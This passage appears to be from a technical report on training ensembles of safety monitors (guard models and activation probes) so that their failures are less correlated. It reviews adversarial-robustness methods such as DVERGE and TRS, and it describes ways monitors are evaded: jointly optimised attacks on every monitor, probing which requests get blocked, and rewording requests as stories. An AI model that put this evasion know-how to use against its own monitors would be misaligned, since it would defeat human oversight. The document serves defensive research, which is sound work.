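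A developer might try to get diversity without this drawback by combining different architectures. Abe and colleagues tested this by forming more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 independently trained networks. When the members were equally good, ensembles with mixed architectures did slightly better than those with a single architecture. But using stronger members helped much more than mixing architectures, and the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which made very similar predictions. This also held on images that differed from the training data. With decision trees, however, the most diverse ensembles were the best.

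A guard model belongs with the large networks. Probes are harder to classify. They have few parameters, but the benefit of diversity seems to depend on capacity relative to the training data. Abe and colleagues found that, in a simpler type of classifier, this benefit peaked roughly where the model became able to fit every training example. A linear probe that reads 4,096 activations can usually fit any labels on up to about 4,096 examples, so with a small training set it could behave like a large network in this respect.

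Averaging the logits of several linear probes on the same activations is equivalent to using a single linear probe, so disagreement among the probes can't give the ensemble any ability that a single probe lacks. A diversity penalty is more likely to help small non-linear probes, or linear probes combined under a rule that flags an input if any one of them does.

### Language models

In the thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tried negative correlation learning on language models. Yunis trained ensembles of six small models from scratch on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia, which has a similar vocabulary but covers very different topics.

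Partly to avoid the problems of joint training, Yunis trained the models one after another. At each training step, the procedure picked an earlier model at random, averaged its predictions with those of the new model, and rewarded the new model for differing from that average. One version applied the reward only to the probability of the correct next *token* (a word or part of a word). Yunis also tried giving more weight to tokens that an earlier model had predicted badly. These are the cross-entropies on the Wikipedia text, where lower is better:

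| How the models trained | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Independently | 7.68 ± 0.02 |
| Rewarded for different predictions (Jensen–Shannon divergence) | 7.69 ± 0.02 |
| Rewarded for different predictions (squared difference) | 7.69 ± 0.01 |
| Rewarded for a different probability of the correct token | 7.66 ± 0.02 |
| More weight on tokens an earlier model predicted badly | 7.66 ± 0.01 |
| The same, for only the worst-predicted tokens | 7.65 ± 0.02 |

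None of the methods for making the models more different did significantly better or worse than independent training, even though Yunis tuned each method and reported its best version. The ensemble was still useful, since six independently trained small models predicted the new text better than one larger model.

Yunis suggests that the methods can't distinguish differing predictions that are right from those that are wrong. The models may also satisfy a penalty without changing in any useful way. When Yunis penalised language models for having similar internal representations, the representations became less alike, but the gradients of the models' prediction loss stayed similar and the ensemble did no better. With image classifiers, the same penalty had raised accuracy on a new task from 29.8% to 35.7%.

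This is a fairly weak test of how the penalty would affect guard models. If the cross-entropies use natural logarithms, a value of 7.68 is equivalent to guessing among more than 2,000 equally likely tokens. All the ensembles predicted the new text badly, and a penalty might work better with models that have learned more. Guard models also start from a pretrained model and choose between two labels, whereas these models learned from scratch to predict the next token.

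### Average accuracy and joint misses

All these studies measured the quality of a combined prediction, averaged over many inputs. An operator with an any-flag rule cares about attacks that every monitor misses, and a penalty could reduce those while making each monitor slightly worse. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of attacks with an error correlation φ of 0.5, so 5.5% of attacks get past both. If a penalty raised each miss rate to 12% but lowered φ to 0.2, only 3.6% would get past both. Even at the higher miss rate, fewer attacks would get past both monitors than before as long as φ fell below about 0.38, although the monitors' average accuracy would be lower.

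The negative results don't rule out a benefit for monitors, but they make one less likely, because the penalty in Abe and colleagues' experiments mostly created disagreement on inputs that an ordinary ensemble got right. Disagreement on those inputs doesn't reduce the number that all the monitors miss, and it can mean that one monitor misses something it would otherwise have caught.

*Assessing the Impact of Diversity on the Resilience of Deep Learning Ensembles*, by Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, is the closest test of independent failure. Starting from Littlewood and Miller's model of software failures, they trained ensembles of three ResNet-50 networks, hoping that the members would fail on different images, and tested them on ImageNet photographs with simulated damage such as lines or water drops. Explicit penalties didn't improve resistance to the damage, and with λ above 0.2 the networks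 failed to learn. A loss that balanced the ensemble's error against the members' errors, which is a form of partial joint training, did significantly better than the explicit penalties on three of the four types of damage. An ensemble of different architectures made more varied predictions than any ensemble trained with a penalty, but mixing architectures often did no better than the best member alone. Rosales and colleagues measured the accuracy of the combined prediction, not how often all three members failed.

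The training signals show more directly what the penalty does to misses. The table compares λ = 0 with λ = 0.5 for two attacks, using cross-entropy and averaged logits:

| Attack | Monitors' outputs | Signals at λ = 0 | Signals at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor misses it | 0.95 and 0.10 | −0.05 and −0.90 | −0.23 and −0.65 |
| Both miss it | 0.04 and 0.02 | −0.96 and −0.98 | −0.97 and −0.98 |

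When both monitors confidently miss an attack, they agree, so the penalty has almost no direct effect. It works indirectly, by reducing the pressure on each monitor to learn attacks that the other already catches. Attacks that both miss then make up a larger share of what each monitor still has to learn. This may free capacity for these attacks in a small model that can't learn everything. A large model that can fit all its training examples gains much less, which may be another reason why penalties helped small networks more.

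Reducing that pressure also removes backup. The second monitor is trained less strongly to recognise the attack it missed, so the set may depend on a single monitor for that class of attack. This makes little difference if future attacks resemble the training examples, but if an attacker finds a variation that gets past that monitor, the others may not catch it either. A low φ on a fixed test set could therefore come from a division of labour that makes the monitors easier to attack as a group.

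### Applying the penalty only to missed attacks

Abe and colleagues conclude that a useful penalty would have to act only on predictions that would otherwise be wrong. Nobody can identify these in advance on new inputs, but a developer does know the labels of the training examples. The signal for monitor i could be

(qᵢ − y) − λ·w·(qᵢ − q̄)

where w is 1 for harmful examples that at least one monitor currently misses and 0 for everything else. This would leave confident, correct predictions alone. It would also avoid rewarding disagreement on harmless examples, where an operator with an any-flag rule wants the monitors to agree. The developer could even make λ negative on harmless examples to encourage shared false alarms. Abe and colleagues' finding that large networks usually tolerate pressure to agree suggests that this might cost little accuracy.

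The restriction doesn't solve the problem in the table, though. Where both monitors miss an attack with similar scores, the penalty still has almost no effect. A loss that directly represents the any-flag rule would do more. For a harmful example it could be

−ln(1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂))

which is small if either monitor recognises the attack. For the attack that both monitors miss, the signals would be −0.64 for the monitor with output 0.04 and −0.32 for the one with 0.02. The monitor that is already slightly more suspicious would learn the attack faster, and the two would tend to specialise. For the attack that only one monitor misses, both signals would be below 0.05 in size, so the second monitor would have almost no reason to learn it. This loss would therefore remove even more of the backup. It is also a form of joint training, so a developer would have to check that each monitor still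 works when the other is absent.

Either approach needs enough missed attacks to learn from. A large guard model may classify nearly all its training examples correctly, so w is almost always 0 and the penalty has almost no effect. The developer would then need human red-teamers or attack generators to produce new attacks that the current monitors miss, and would have to set some aside for testing. If only a few such attacks are available, the monitors might learn their superficial features. Yunis raises a similar concern about methods that train later models on an ever smaller set of mistakes.

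Existing experiments are only loosely related to this proposal. Rosales and colleagues tried a selective penalty that didn't help, but they switched it off when a prediction was wrong, which is the opposite of what is proposed here. Yunis used a more similar method, giving extra weight to badly predicted tokens, and found no significant gain. Neither study trained a safety classifier or measured joint misses, and neither did Abe and colleagues or Jeffares and colleagues. Their penalties also compare only the models' outputs, while other methods penalise similar gradients or reward disagreement on unlabelled data.

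For guard models, independent training is the sensible default, and a developer with spare compute will probably gain more from a stronger model or a different type of monitor than from a penalty. A penalty is more worth trying on small non-linear probes, because they resemble the networks that benefited in earlier experiments and a developer can train many of them on stored activations with little compute. A fair trial would compare penalised probes with the same number of independently trained ones, set both groups to the same combined false-alarm rate, and count the attacks that get past every probe in each group.

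## Training monitors so that an attack on one does not fool the others

The penalties in negative correlation learning compare the monitors' outputs on training examples. An attacker starts from an example that the monitors flag and changes it until they don't, so the attack's success depends on how each monitor's score responds to changes. Two monitors can give ordinary texts quite different scores and still respond similarly to the same edit.

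A linear approximation makes this clear. Let zᵢ(x) be monitor i's score on a harmful input x, and suppose the monitor flags any score above zero. After a small change δ to the input, the score is about

zᵢ(x) + gᵢ·δ

where gᵢ is the *input gradient*, the list of rates at which the score changes with each part of the input. A penalty on outputs acts on zᵢ(x) and puts no direct pressure on gᵢ. Suppose two monitors give an attack scores of 1 and 3 and have the same gradient, of length 1. Their outputs are far apart, but a change of size 3 gets past both, and the second monitor alone would have required that much. If both scores are 2 and the gradients are perpendicular, a change of size 2 gets past the first monitor and leaves the second one's score at 2. These outputs are identical, yet the attack doesn't transfer.

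The attacker can still get past both monitors in the second case by changing the input along both gradients at once. If both scores are m, both gradients have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is c, the smallest change that gets past both has size

m·√(2/(1+c))

If m is the size of the smallest change that gets past either monitor alone, the smallest change that gets past both has size m when their gradients are identical and 1.41m when they are perpendicular. This size grows without limit as the gradients approach opposite directions. In this simple case, perpendicular gradients completely prevent an attack on one monitor from transferring to the other, but a single attack on both needs to be only 41% larger.

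### Attacks on image classifiers

Most methods for reducing transfer date from 2019 to 2022 and concern *adversarial examples*, images that an attacker alters slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Researchers usually test these methods on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The attacker may change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most ε, which is commonly about 0.03. The standard attack, *projected gradient descent*, changes the image in small steps in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. After each step, it resets any colour value outside the limit to the nearest allowed value.

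In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the ensemble's weights and uses the ensemble's gradients. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker optimises the image against a substitute model and then tries it on the ensemble. *Robust accuracy* is the share of attacked images that the ensemble still classifies correctly.

### ADP: different predictions over the wrong classes

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, argued that rewarding accurate networks for making different errors would cost too much accuracy. They therefore left the probability of the right class alone and diversified only the probabilities of the wrong ones. Their method, ADP (adaptive diversity promoting), minimises

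sum of the members' cross-entropies − α·H − β·log det(MᵀM)

H is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction. M has one column per member, which lists that member's probabilities for the wrong classes, rescaled to length 1. The determinant is 1 if all the columns are perpendicular and 0 if any two are the same. Since probabilities can't be negative, two columns are perpendicular only if the members put probability on entirely different wrong classes. For a picture of a cat, one member might put all its wrong-class probability on "dog" and another on "frog".

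At each training step, the procedure runs all the members on the same batch, computes this loss and updates each member. The loss needs the entropy term because, as Pang and colleagues proved, the best solution without it gives the right class a probability of 1, which leaves no probability for the members to spread differently over the wrong classes.

ADP needs at least as many wrong classes as ensemble members, so it can't work for a monitor that only decides between safe and harmful. With only one wrong class, each member's rescaled column is the number 1, and the determinant is always 0 for two or more members. ADP also compares only the members' outputs on training images, not how those outputs change when the images change.

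### GAL: input gradients that point in different directions

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalised similar gradients directly. Their gradient alignment loss, or GAL, is

log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b))

where the sum runs over all pairs of members and g is the gradient of a member's loss with respect to the image. This is a smooth substitute for the highest similarity between any two members. For each batch, the procedure computes every member's gradient, compares all the pairs, adds the penalty to the average cross-entropy and updates the members. The update involves differentiating the gradients again. That works poorly with a common type of network unit that makes many gradient entries exactly zero, so Kariyappa and Qureshi used a variant that doesn't.

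They tested ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with transfer attacks. At ε = 0.03, the attack that worked best against the GAL ensemble cut its accuracy to 50% and an ordinary ensemble's to 10%. GAL training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.9% to 84.0%. At ε = 0.09, the same attack cut the GAL ensemble's accuracy to 12%, so the training helped mainly against small changes to the images.

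### DVERGE: training on the other members' weaknesses

A gradient describes only the first small step of an attack. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, instead trained each member on altered images that exploit the other members' weaknesses:

1. Train every member on ordinary images, starting from its own random weights.
2. At the start of each pass through the data, pick one layer of the network at random.
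3. Pair each image x in a batch with a randomly chosen image xₛ, whose label is yₛ.
4. For each member j, search for an image x′ⱼ that differs from xₛ by at most ε in each colour value but produces almost the same activations as x in member j at the chosen layer.
5. Update each member to classify the images made from all the other members as yₛ.

The loss for member i is

Σ Lᵢ(x′ⱼ, yₛ)

where Lᵢ is its cross-entropy and the sum runs over all the other members. If x shows a cat and xₛ a ship, x′ⱼ looks like a ship to a person, but member j tends to classify it as a cat. The other members learn to classify it as a ship. Member j doesn't train on images made from itself, so it can keep its weakness while the others learn not to share it. Yang and colleagues first considered simply maximising the other members' loss for the label "cat", but that loss has no upper limit, so training could diverge.

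In an ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks trained with the method, only 3–6% of the attacks that succeeded against one member also fooled another. When the team tested the earlier methods, 60–70% of attacks transferred between ADP members, and more than 80% transferred between two of the three GAL members.

The reduction was less uniform in larger ensembles. When the team trained five members with ε = 0.07, 79% of the attacks on the second member also fooled the fourth, and 48% of the attacks on the fourth fooled the second, although most other pairs shared few attacks. The team had no explanation and used ε = 0.05 for its main results with five members. An average over pairs could easily hide a pair that shares many attacks, so a developer should check each pair.

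### TRS: dissimilar gradients and smooth models

*TRS* (2021) gives mathematical limits on transfer and a training method based on them. Consider an attacker who may change an image by a total length of at most ε and wants two models to predict the same wrong label. The upper limit is

P(both fooled) ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − εB·(1 + √((1+S)/2)) − βε²)

The quantities are:

- ξ₁ and ξ₂, the models' average losses on unaltered images
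- ℓ, the lowest loss that either model gives the wrong label on any unaltered image
- B, an upper limit on the length of the gradients
- S, the highest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients on any input
- β, the fastest rate at which either gradient can change as the input changes (a smooth model has a small β)

The limit applies only if the denominator is positive. The square root is the reciprocal of the factor √(2/(1+c)) from the linear example. It appears because a change of fixed length can't align closely with two dissimilar gradients at once. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the change, so the limit also covers attacks optimised against both models.

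For example, suppose the two average losses add up to 0.1, ℓ = 5, εB = 2 and βε² = 0.5. The limit is 20% if the gradients can be identical and 9% if they are always perpendicular. If the models are less smooth, with βε² = 1, the limit for perpendicular gradients rises to 17%. At βε² = 1.6, the denominator is negative and the theorem gives no limit.

There is also a lower limit for attacks that usually work on the first model. It has the form

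P(both fooled) ≥ C − k·√(1 − S′)

where S′ is the lowest similarity between the gradients on any input, and C and k depend on the two models separately. If the models are smooth and their gradients are always similar, many attacks must transfer. Less smoothness lowers C and raises k, which weakens this guarantee. Both limits use the most extreme similarity over all possible inputs, which nobody can measure for a real network. They help explain which properties to train for, but they don't certify a trained ensemble.

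The training method adds this penalty for each pair of models:

λ₁·|cos(g₁, g₂)| + λ₂·max(‖g₁(x̂)‖ + ‖g₂(x̂)‖)

The maximum is over images x̂ close to the training image x. Keeping gradients short throughout that neighbourhood is a practical substitute for smoothness. For each batch, the procedure searches for the nearby image with the longest gradients, using six gradient steps. It then adds the average penalty over all pairs to the average cross-entropy and updates the models. The neighbourhood grows during training.

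The absolute value in the *TRS* penalty makes perpendicular gradients the target. GAL's penalty is lowest when two gradients are opposite, which *TRS* treats as making the models contradict each other. For two monitors under an any-flag rule, opposite gradients on a harmful text would be ideal, since any small edit that lowered one score would raise the other. Training for this would be difficult, because some edits make a text less harmful and should lower both scores.

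The smoothness term turned out to be essential. Against white-box projected gradient descent at ε = 0.01, the full method had a robust accuracy of 50.5%, but penalising only gradient similarity gave 0%. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *'What's in the box?!'*, found much the same. When they trained three models with a penalty on gradient similarity alone, the models classified only 21% of the images correctly that the team had optimised against another member. Adding a direct penalty on transfer raised this to 96%. That penalty is

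max(Lᵢ(x + ε·gⱼ) − Lᵢ(x), 0)

which is the increase in model i's loss when the image changes along model j's gradient. The team also used a version for attacks that limit each colour value separately.

### Transfer and accuracy side by side

The table compares ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial training*, in the last row, trains the ensemble on attacks against itself without trying to diversify its members.

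| Method | Attacks that transfer between members | Accuracy, unaltered images | Transfer attack, ε = 0.03 | White-box attack, ε = 0.01 | White-box attack, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 93.9% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| ADP | 60–70% | 92.8% | 0% | 9.3% | 0% |
| GAL | Over 80% for one pair | 88.3% | 39.8% | 9.3% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 3–6% | 91.3% | 51.0% | 37.4% | 2.2% |
| TRS | – | 86.7% | 65.8% | 50.5% | – |
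| Adversarial training | – | 77.2% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 48.2% |

The TRS figures come from the TRS evaluation, and the others come from Yang and colleagues. The two evaluations agree closely on DVERGE, so the rows are roughly comparable. *TRS* also reports low transfer between members at ε = 0.04.

The rate at which attacks transfer between an ensemble's members does not reliably predict the other results in the table. One pair of GAL members shared more attacks than any ADP pair, yet GAL kept 40% accuracy against attacks transferred from outside the ensemble, while ADP fell to 0%. DVERGE almost eliminated transfer between its members but still misclassified nearly every image in the stronger white-box test. Adversarial training did best in all the attack tests but had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images. In a monitor, that lower accuracy would probably mean more false alarms.

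The substitute models in these transfer attacks were ordinary ensembles. When Yang and colleagues let the attacker use substitutes trained with the same method as the target, DVERGE's accuracy fell from 51% to 24% and GAL's from 40% to 14%. A developer who tests only attacks transferred from ordinary models will therefore underestimate an attacker who knows the training method.

Achieving low transfer also took a lot of compute. On one graphics card, training three members took 1 hour with the ordinary method, 2 hours with ADP, 7.5 with GAL, 10.5 with DVERGE and 11.5 with adversarial training. In a separate comparison on different hardware, one pass through CIFAR-10 took nearly four times as long with TRS as with DVERGE.

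### How the claims held up

There were early reasons to doubt ensemble defences. In 2017, He and colleagues had combined several weak defences and found that the combination was still weak against a white-box attacker. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, later tested 13 published defences, three of them ensembles, with attacks designed for each one. Pang and colleagues had reported a robust accuracy of 48.4% for their strongest ADP ensemble at ε = 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues took the same trained networks and gradually improved the attack:

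| Change to the attack | ADP's robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original attack | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Adding an attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original | 5% |
| Repeating that attack on the remaining images | 0% |

The original attack took ten steps of size ε/10, so a colour value could reach its limit only if every step went in the same direction. The attacks in the original evaluation were also very similar, so using several added little information. ADP had appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained network, which was a warning sign.

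The other two ensembles did little better. One gave each network a different labelling task and combined the results with an error-correcting code. Its accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell from a reported 57% to less than 5%. The second took a majority vote among three networks with different numerical precision. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 1.5% by attacking the plain average of the three networks' probabilities rather than the vote itself.

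Weak attacks may also explain the results for gradient-based negative correlation, which Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble*. Luo and colleagues replaced the penalty on outputs with two penalties on input gradients. For member i, these are:

cos(gᵢ, ḡ)·Σ cos(gⱼ, ḡ)

(‖gᵢ‖ − n)·Σ (‖gⱼ‖ − n) / n²

The sums run over the other members, ḡ is the average gradient and n is the average gradient length. Each step computes both penalties for every member, adds their weighted average to the cross-entropy and updates all members together.

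The first penalty discourages the members' gradients from all aligning with their average. The second is meant to balance the gradient lengths so that no member is especially easy to attack, but like the penalty on outputs, it simplifies to a negative square, −(‖gᵢ‖ − n)²/n², so minimising it pushes the lengths apart.

With three ResNet-20 networks, the method raised accuracy against projected gradient descent at ε = 0.01 from 57% to 65%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 86.4% to 84.4%. The ordinary ensemble's 57% is suspiciously high, since Yang and colleagues measured 1.1% for a similar ensemble at the same ε. Luo and colleagues also trained on noisy images, which may explain part of the difference. But each step of their attack was as large as the total change allowed, so the attack could easily overshoot, and the gain of eight percentage points is therefore weak evidence of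 robustness.

DVERGE passed some of the checks that ADP failed. Increasing the attack from 50 to 1,000 steps lowered DVERGE's white-box accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. At ε = 0.01, *TRS* measured its accuracy as 37.1% under projected gradient descent and 37.6% under a version that adjusts its own step size, both close to the original 37.4%. Another attack in *TRS*, which balances the size of the change against success instead of limiting each colour value, reduced DVERGE's accuracy to 0.2% or less. Under the same attack, TRS had 11.7% accuracy at one setting and 0.1% at another. These results aren't directly comparable with the others because the permitted changes differ.

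The team that developed TRS produced all the TRS results described here. ADP lost all its measured robustness when outsiders adapted their attacks to it, so a developer should treat the TRS figures as upper estimates.

Hiding the weights isn't a complete solution either. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine defences, including ADP, against attackers without access to the weights. These attackers could send images to the defence and train a substitute on its answers. Seven of the nine defences improved on an undefended network by less than 25%. An outsider could try the same with a monitor by observing which requests it blocks.

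### One attack on every member

A transfer test asks whether an attack on one member happens to fool another. An attacker who knows about several members can optimise against all of them together. The experiments by Abdelnabi and Fritz show how different the results can be. They trained *adversarially disjoint* models, which have the same task but share as few attacks as possible. With four such models, accuracy on unaltered images was 94.0%, practically the same as for ordinary training. They then attacked the models at ε = 0.031, using the average of the outputs of those the attacker knew:

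| Models the attacker knew | Accuracy of those models | Accuracy of the other models |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | 89–96% |
| Two | 0% | 91–97% |
| Three | 0–0.1% | 97–98% |
| All four | 0–0.1% | – |

The last row is the most relevant to an any-flag rule. The attack fooled each of the four models individually, not just their average prediction, so almost no attacked image would have got a correct answer from any of them.

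The linear approximation helps to explain this result. If M monitors give the same score m and their gradients are perpendicular and of length 1, a change of size m·√M fools all of them. Fooling four monitors takes a change only twice as large as fooling one, even though no attack on a single monitor transfers to the others. If a very small change is enough to fool each monitor, a change twice that size may still be well within the attacker's limit. Robustness therefore depends on how hard each monitor is to fool as well as on how few attacks the monitors share.

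Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest giving different users different models, so that someone who obtains one learns little about the rest. If an operator hosts the monitors itself, sending each request to one at random would waste much of the benefit of having different monitors. If an attack always gets past one of four monitors and gets past each of the others 7% of the time, it would succeed on about 30% of attempts, and the attacker could try again. Running all four and flagging a request if any of them flags it would be much safer against that attack, though it would use more compute and could raise more false alarms.

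Low transfer is most valuable when at least one monitor remains unknown to the attacker. In the experiment, a fourth model still classified nearly all the images correctly when the attacker had the other three. An operator who uses a public guard model could pair it with a private monitor trained to resist attacks on the public one. An attacker would still learn something about the private monitor each time it blocked a request.

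### What changes for text

The experiments on these methods used images and included no text classifiers, guard models or probes, so they don't show how much the methods would help language-model monitors. Applying the methods to text would also require several changes.

A colour value can change by any small amount, but someone who edits a text replaces whole tokens. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its *embedding*. When a token with embedding e′ replaces one with embedding e, the change in score estimated from the gradient is g·(e′ − e). This estimate can be poor because the replacement is a large jump. The smoothness term in the upper limit from *TRS* grows with the square of ε, so for jumps this large the denominator could easily be negative, and the theorem would then give no limit.

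Gradient similarity also depends on how the monitors represent tokens. If two monitors compute the same function but their embeddings differ by a rotation, as in Gupta and colleagues' account of transfer, their gradients can be nearly perpendicular. GAL would then treat the monitors as diverse even though every text attack that fools one also fools the other. If two monitors divide text into different tokens, their gradients don't have matching entries to compare. A gradient penalty therefore makes more sense for monitors that share a fixed embedding layer. Alternatively, a developer could apply the same list of edits to each text and compare how each monitor's scores change.

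Methods that use actual attacks avoid this problem, because any monitor can process a rewritten text. A text version of DVERGE could start from harmful texts that every monitor flags and search for rewrites that one monitor misses. A separate judge would check whether each rewrite was still harmful, and the developer would then train the other monitors to flag the ones that were. This check is needed because a rewrite can lose its harmful meaning, and training monitors to flag harmless text would add false alarms. Image researchers can skip it because they assume a tiny change in colour leaves the correct label the same.

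DVERGE keeps each model's own missed attacks out of its training data because learning to resist every attack makes image classifiers much less accurate on ordinary images. If a guard model can learn from all the rewritten attacks without raising more false alarms, there is less reason to do this, and training every monitor on all of them is simpler. A developer should compare any diversity method with that option at the same combined false-alarm rate. In Yang and colleagues' closest comparison, adding DVERGE to adversarial training in a three-model ensemble raised accuracy on unaltered images from 77.2% to 81.4% but lowered accuracy under white-box attack at ε = 0.03 from 48.2% to 44.1%.

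Text attacks also have no natural equivalent of the limit ε. An attacker can rewrite a whole request as long as it still gets them what they want. The image methods worked best against tiny changes. As ε rose from 0.03 to 0.07, accuracy against transfer attacks fell from 51% to 1.5% for DVERGE and from 66% to 27% for TRS. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, requests rewritten as stories often got past both the probe and the language model. These rewrites are probably more like large changes to an image than small ones.

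Another difficulty is that developers often build guard models from the same pretrained model, whereas Yang and colleagues started each image classifier from different random weights. If two guard models start as exact copies, any input produces the same activations in both. DVERGE's altered inputs would then exploit both models equally, so each would in effect train on its own weaknesses. At least at first, this would be similar to adversarial training, and the models might never become very different. Using different pretrained models would avoid starting from exact copies, although many attacks also work across models from different companies.

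The number of labels also matters. When an attack fools two of three image classifiers, they may choose different wrong classes, and the average can still favour the right one. Monitors with only two labels lack this advantage, because those that are fooled all choose the same wrong label. The image experiments also counted every kind of misclassification, but an attacker mainly wants monitors to label harmful text as safe. A developer could therefore apply the transfer penalty only to harmful examples.

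Testing these ideas on probes first would take relatively little compute. Two linear probes that read the same layer can be fooled by the same attack even if their weight vectors w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular, because an outsider can change the activations only by changing the text. The input gradient of probe i is Jᵀwᵢ, where J describes how the activations respond to changes in the input embeddings, and perpendicular weight vectors can still have input gradients that point in almost the same direction. Training each probe on rewrites that another probe missed would address this shared weakness more directly, and the protected model would stay fixed throughout. Each new rewrite would still require running that model, so searching for attacks would probably take more compute than training the probes.

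## Training monitors to rely on different features

Two monitors can share a blind spot because they learned to recognise harm by the same cue, even though the training data contained several. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) calls a dataset *underspecified* if different classifiers fit it equally well but would disagree on new inputs. In one collection of chest X-rays, many images of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier can do well on these images by detecting the drain, but then fail on patients who haven't been treated yet. A *shortcut* is a cue, like the drain, that predicts the label in training but not in use.

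### Two cues for harm

Suppose that every harmful request in a training set has a harmful aim and mentions a dangerous topic, and that no harmless request does either. A monitor that looks for topic words and a monitor that judges the user's aim would both get every training example right. They separate only on requests that the training set lacks:

| Request | In the training data | Topic-word monitor | Aim monitor |
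|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful aim, dangerous topic words | Yes | Flags it | Flags it |
| Harmless aim, ordinary words | Yes | Passes it | Passes it |
| Harmless aim, dangerous topic words | No | False alarm | Passes it |
| Harmful aim, ordinary words | No | Miss | Flags it |

Testing on more data of the same kind wouldn't reveal which monitor is which. Training several monitors with different random seeds probably wouldn't produce one of each either, because neural networks tend to learn the simplest cue that works. The post *Different way classifiers can be diverse* predicts that classifiers trained to tell lions from huskies would mostly end up comparing colours, whatever the seed. Models sometimes learn a mixture of cues from ordinary training instead, as *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* (2018) found on small artificial problems, but then the models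 all tend to learn much the same mixture.

Probes trained to detect harmful requests seem to learn shortcuts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on collections of harmful and ordinary requests, and the probes classified new requests from the same collections with over 98% accuracy. The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something innocent while keeping the grammar, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also reworded the requests, the probes flagged at most 17%, so they had been reacting largely to phrasing. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original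 test.

### Local independence training

Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, tried to make classifiers use different cues by penalising similar input gradients. Later methods did much the same to stop attacks from transferring. The paper calls two models f and g *locally independent* at an input x if the small change that raises g's score fastest leaves f's score the same. In the linear approximation used for attack transfer, this happens when the two gradients are perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between the gradients is the correlation between the changes in the two scores when tiny random noise is added to x.

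Local independence training minimises

sum of the members' cross-entropies + λ × sum over pairs of the average cos²(∇fᵢ, ∇fⱼ)

The training steps are much the same as in Kariyappa and Qureshi's method, but squaring the cosine penalizes opposite gradients as much as identical ones. Two models that respond to a cue in opposite ways are still using the same cue.

Ross and colleagues tested small networks on five standard datasets. In the harder version of the test, the networks trained on the half of the examples closest to the average and then classified the rest. The table gives the AUC (the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one). The average error correlation between members is in brackets.

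| Dataset | Different random seeds | Negative correlation learning | Local independence training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.92 (0.9) | 0.94 (0.6) | 0.96 (0.3) |
| Ionosphere | 0.87 (1.0) | 0.90 (0.8) | 0.96 (0.2) |
| Sonar | 0.81 (1.0) | 0.78 (0.5) | 0.81 (0.5) |
| SPECTF | 0.83 (1.0) | 0.81 (0.5) | 0.84 (0.4) |
| Electricity | 0.86 (1.0) | 0.86 (0.9) | 0.87 (0.4) |

The method made errors much less correlated on all five datasets, but clearly improved the ensemble's predictions on only two. The gains were small when the training and test examples came from a random split. The method was easy to tune, with similar results over several orders of magnitude of λ, whereas negative correlation learning needed a carefully chosen λ on two-dimensional test problems. Even then, negative correlation learning mostly shifted the models' decision boundaries among the training points and left their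 behaviour elsewhere the same.

A dataset can support only a limited number of independent models. The artificial problems each had exactly two good cues, so a third independent model would have had no good cue left to learn. On hospital records, *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* reports similar gains from two highly independent models and from thirteen weakly independent ones.

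The penalty would only make linear probes' weight vectors perpendicular if it were applied to the activations the probes use. This may help as little here as it does against attack transfer. If two activations always rise together when a text contains topic words, a probe that uses one and a probe that uses the other can classify every real text the same way. Comparing how the monitors classify real texts avoids this problem.

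### Agreeing on labelled data and disagreeing elsewhere

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed a method called D-BAT (diversity-by-disagreement training). It needs a second collection of examples, without labels, in which the cues no longer coincide. The steps are:

1. Train one model on the labelled data in the ordinary way.
2. Train another model on the same labelled data, with a penalty for agreeing with the existing model on the unlabelled examples.
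3. Repeat for any further members, penalising agreement with all the earlier ones.

For two models, the new model minimises

its loss on the labelled data + α × average of −ln( p₁(1−p₂) + (1−p₁)p₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of "harmful" that the existing and new models give an unlabelled example. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two disagree if each picks its label at random with these probabilities. If the existing model gives a text 0.9, the penalty is 1.71 when the new model also gives 0.9 and 0.20 when it gives 0.1. Pagliardini and colleagues found that training both models at once was unstable, which is why they train one at a time.

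They also proved that the method works in a simple case. In this case, two yes-or-no cues both match the label perfectly in training, the existing model uses one of them, and the unlabelled data contains every combination of cues and labels missing from the training data. The new model then learns to use only the other cue.

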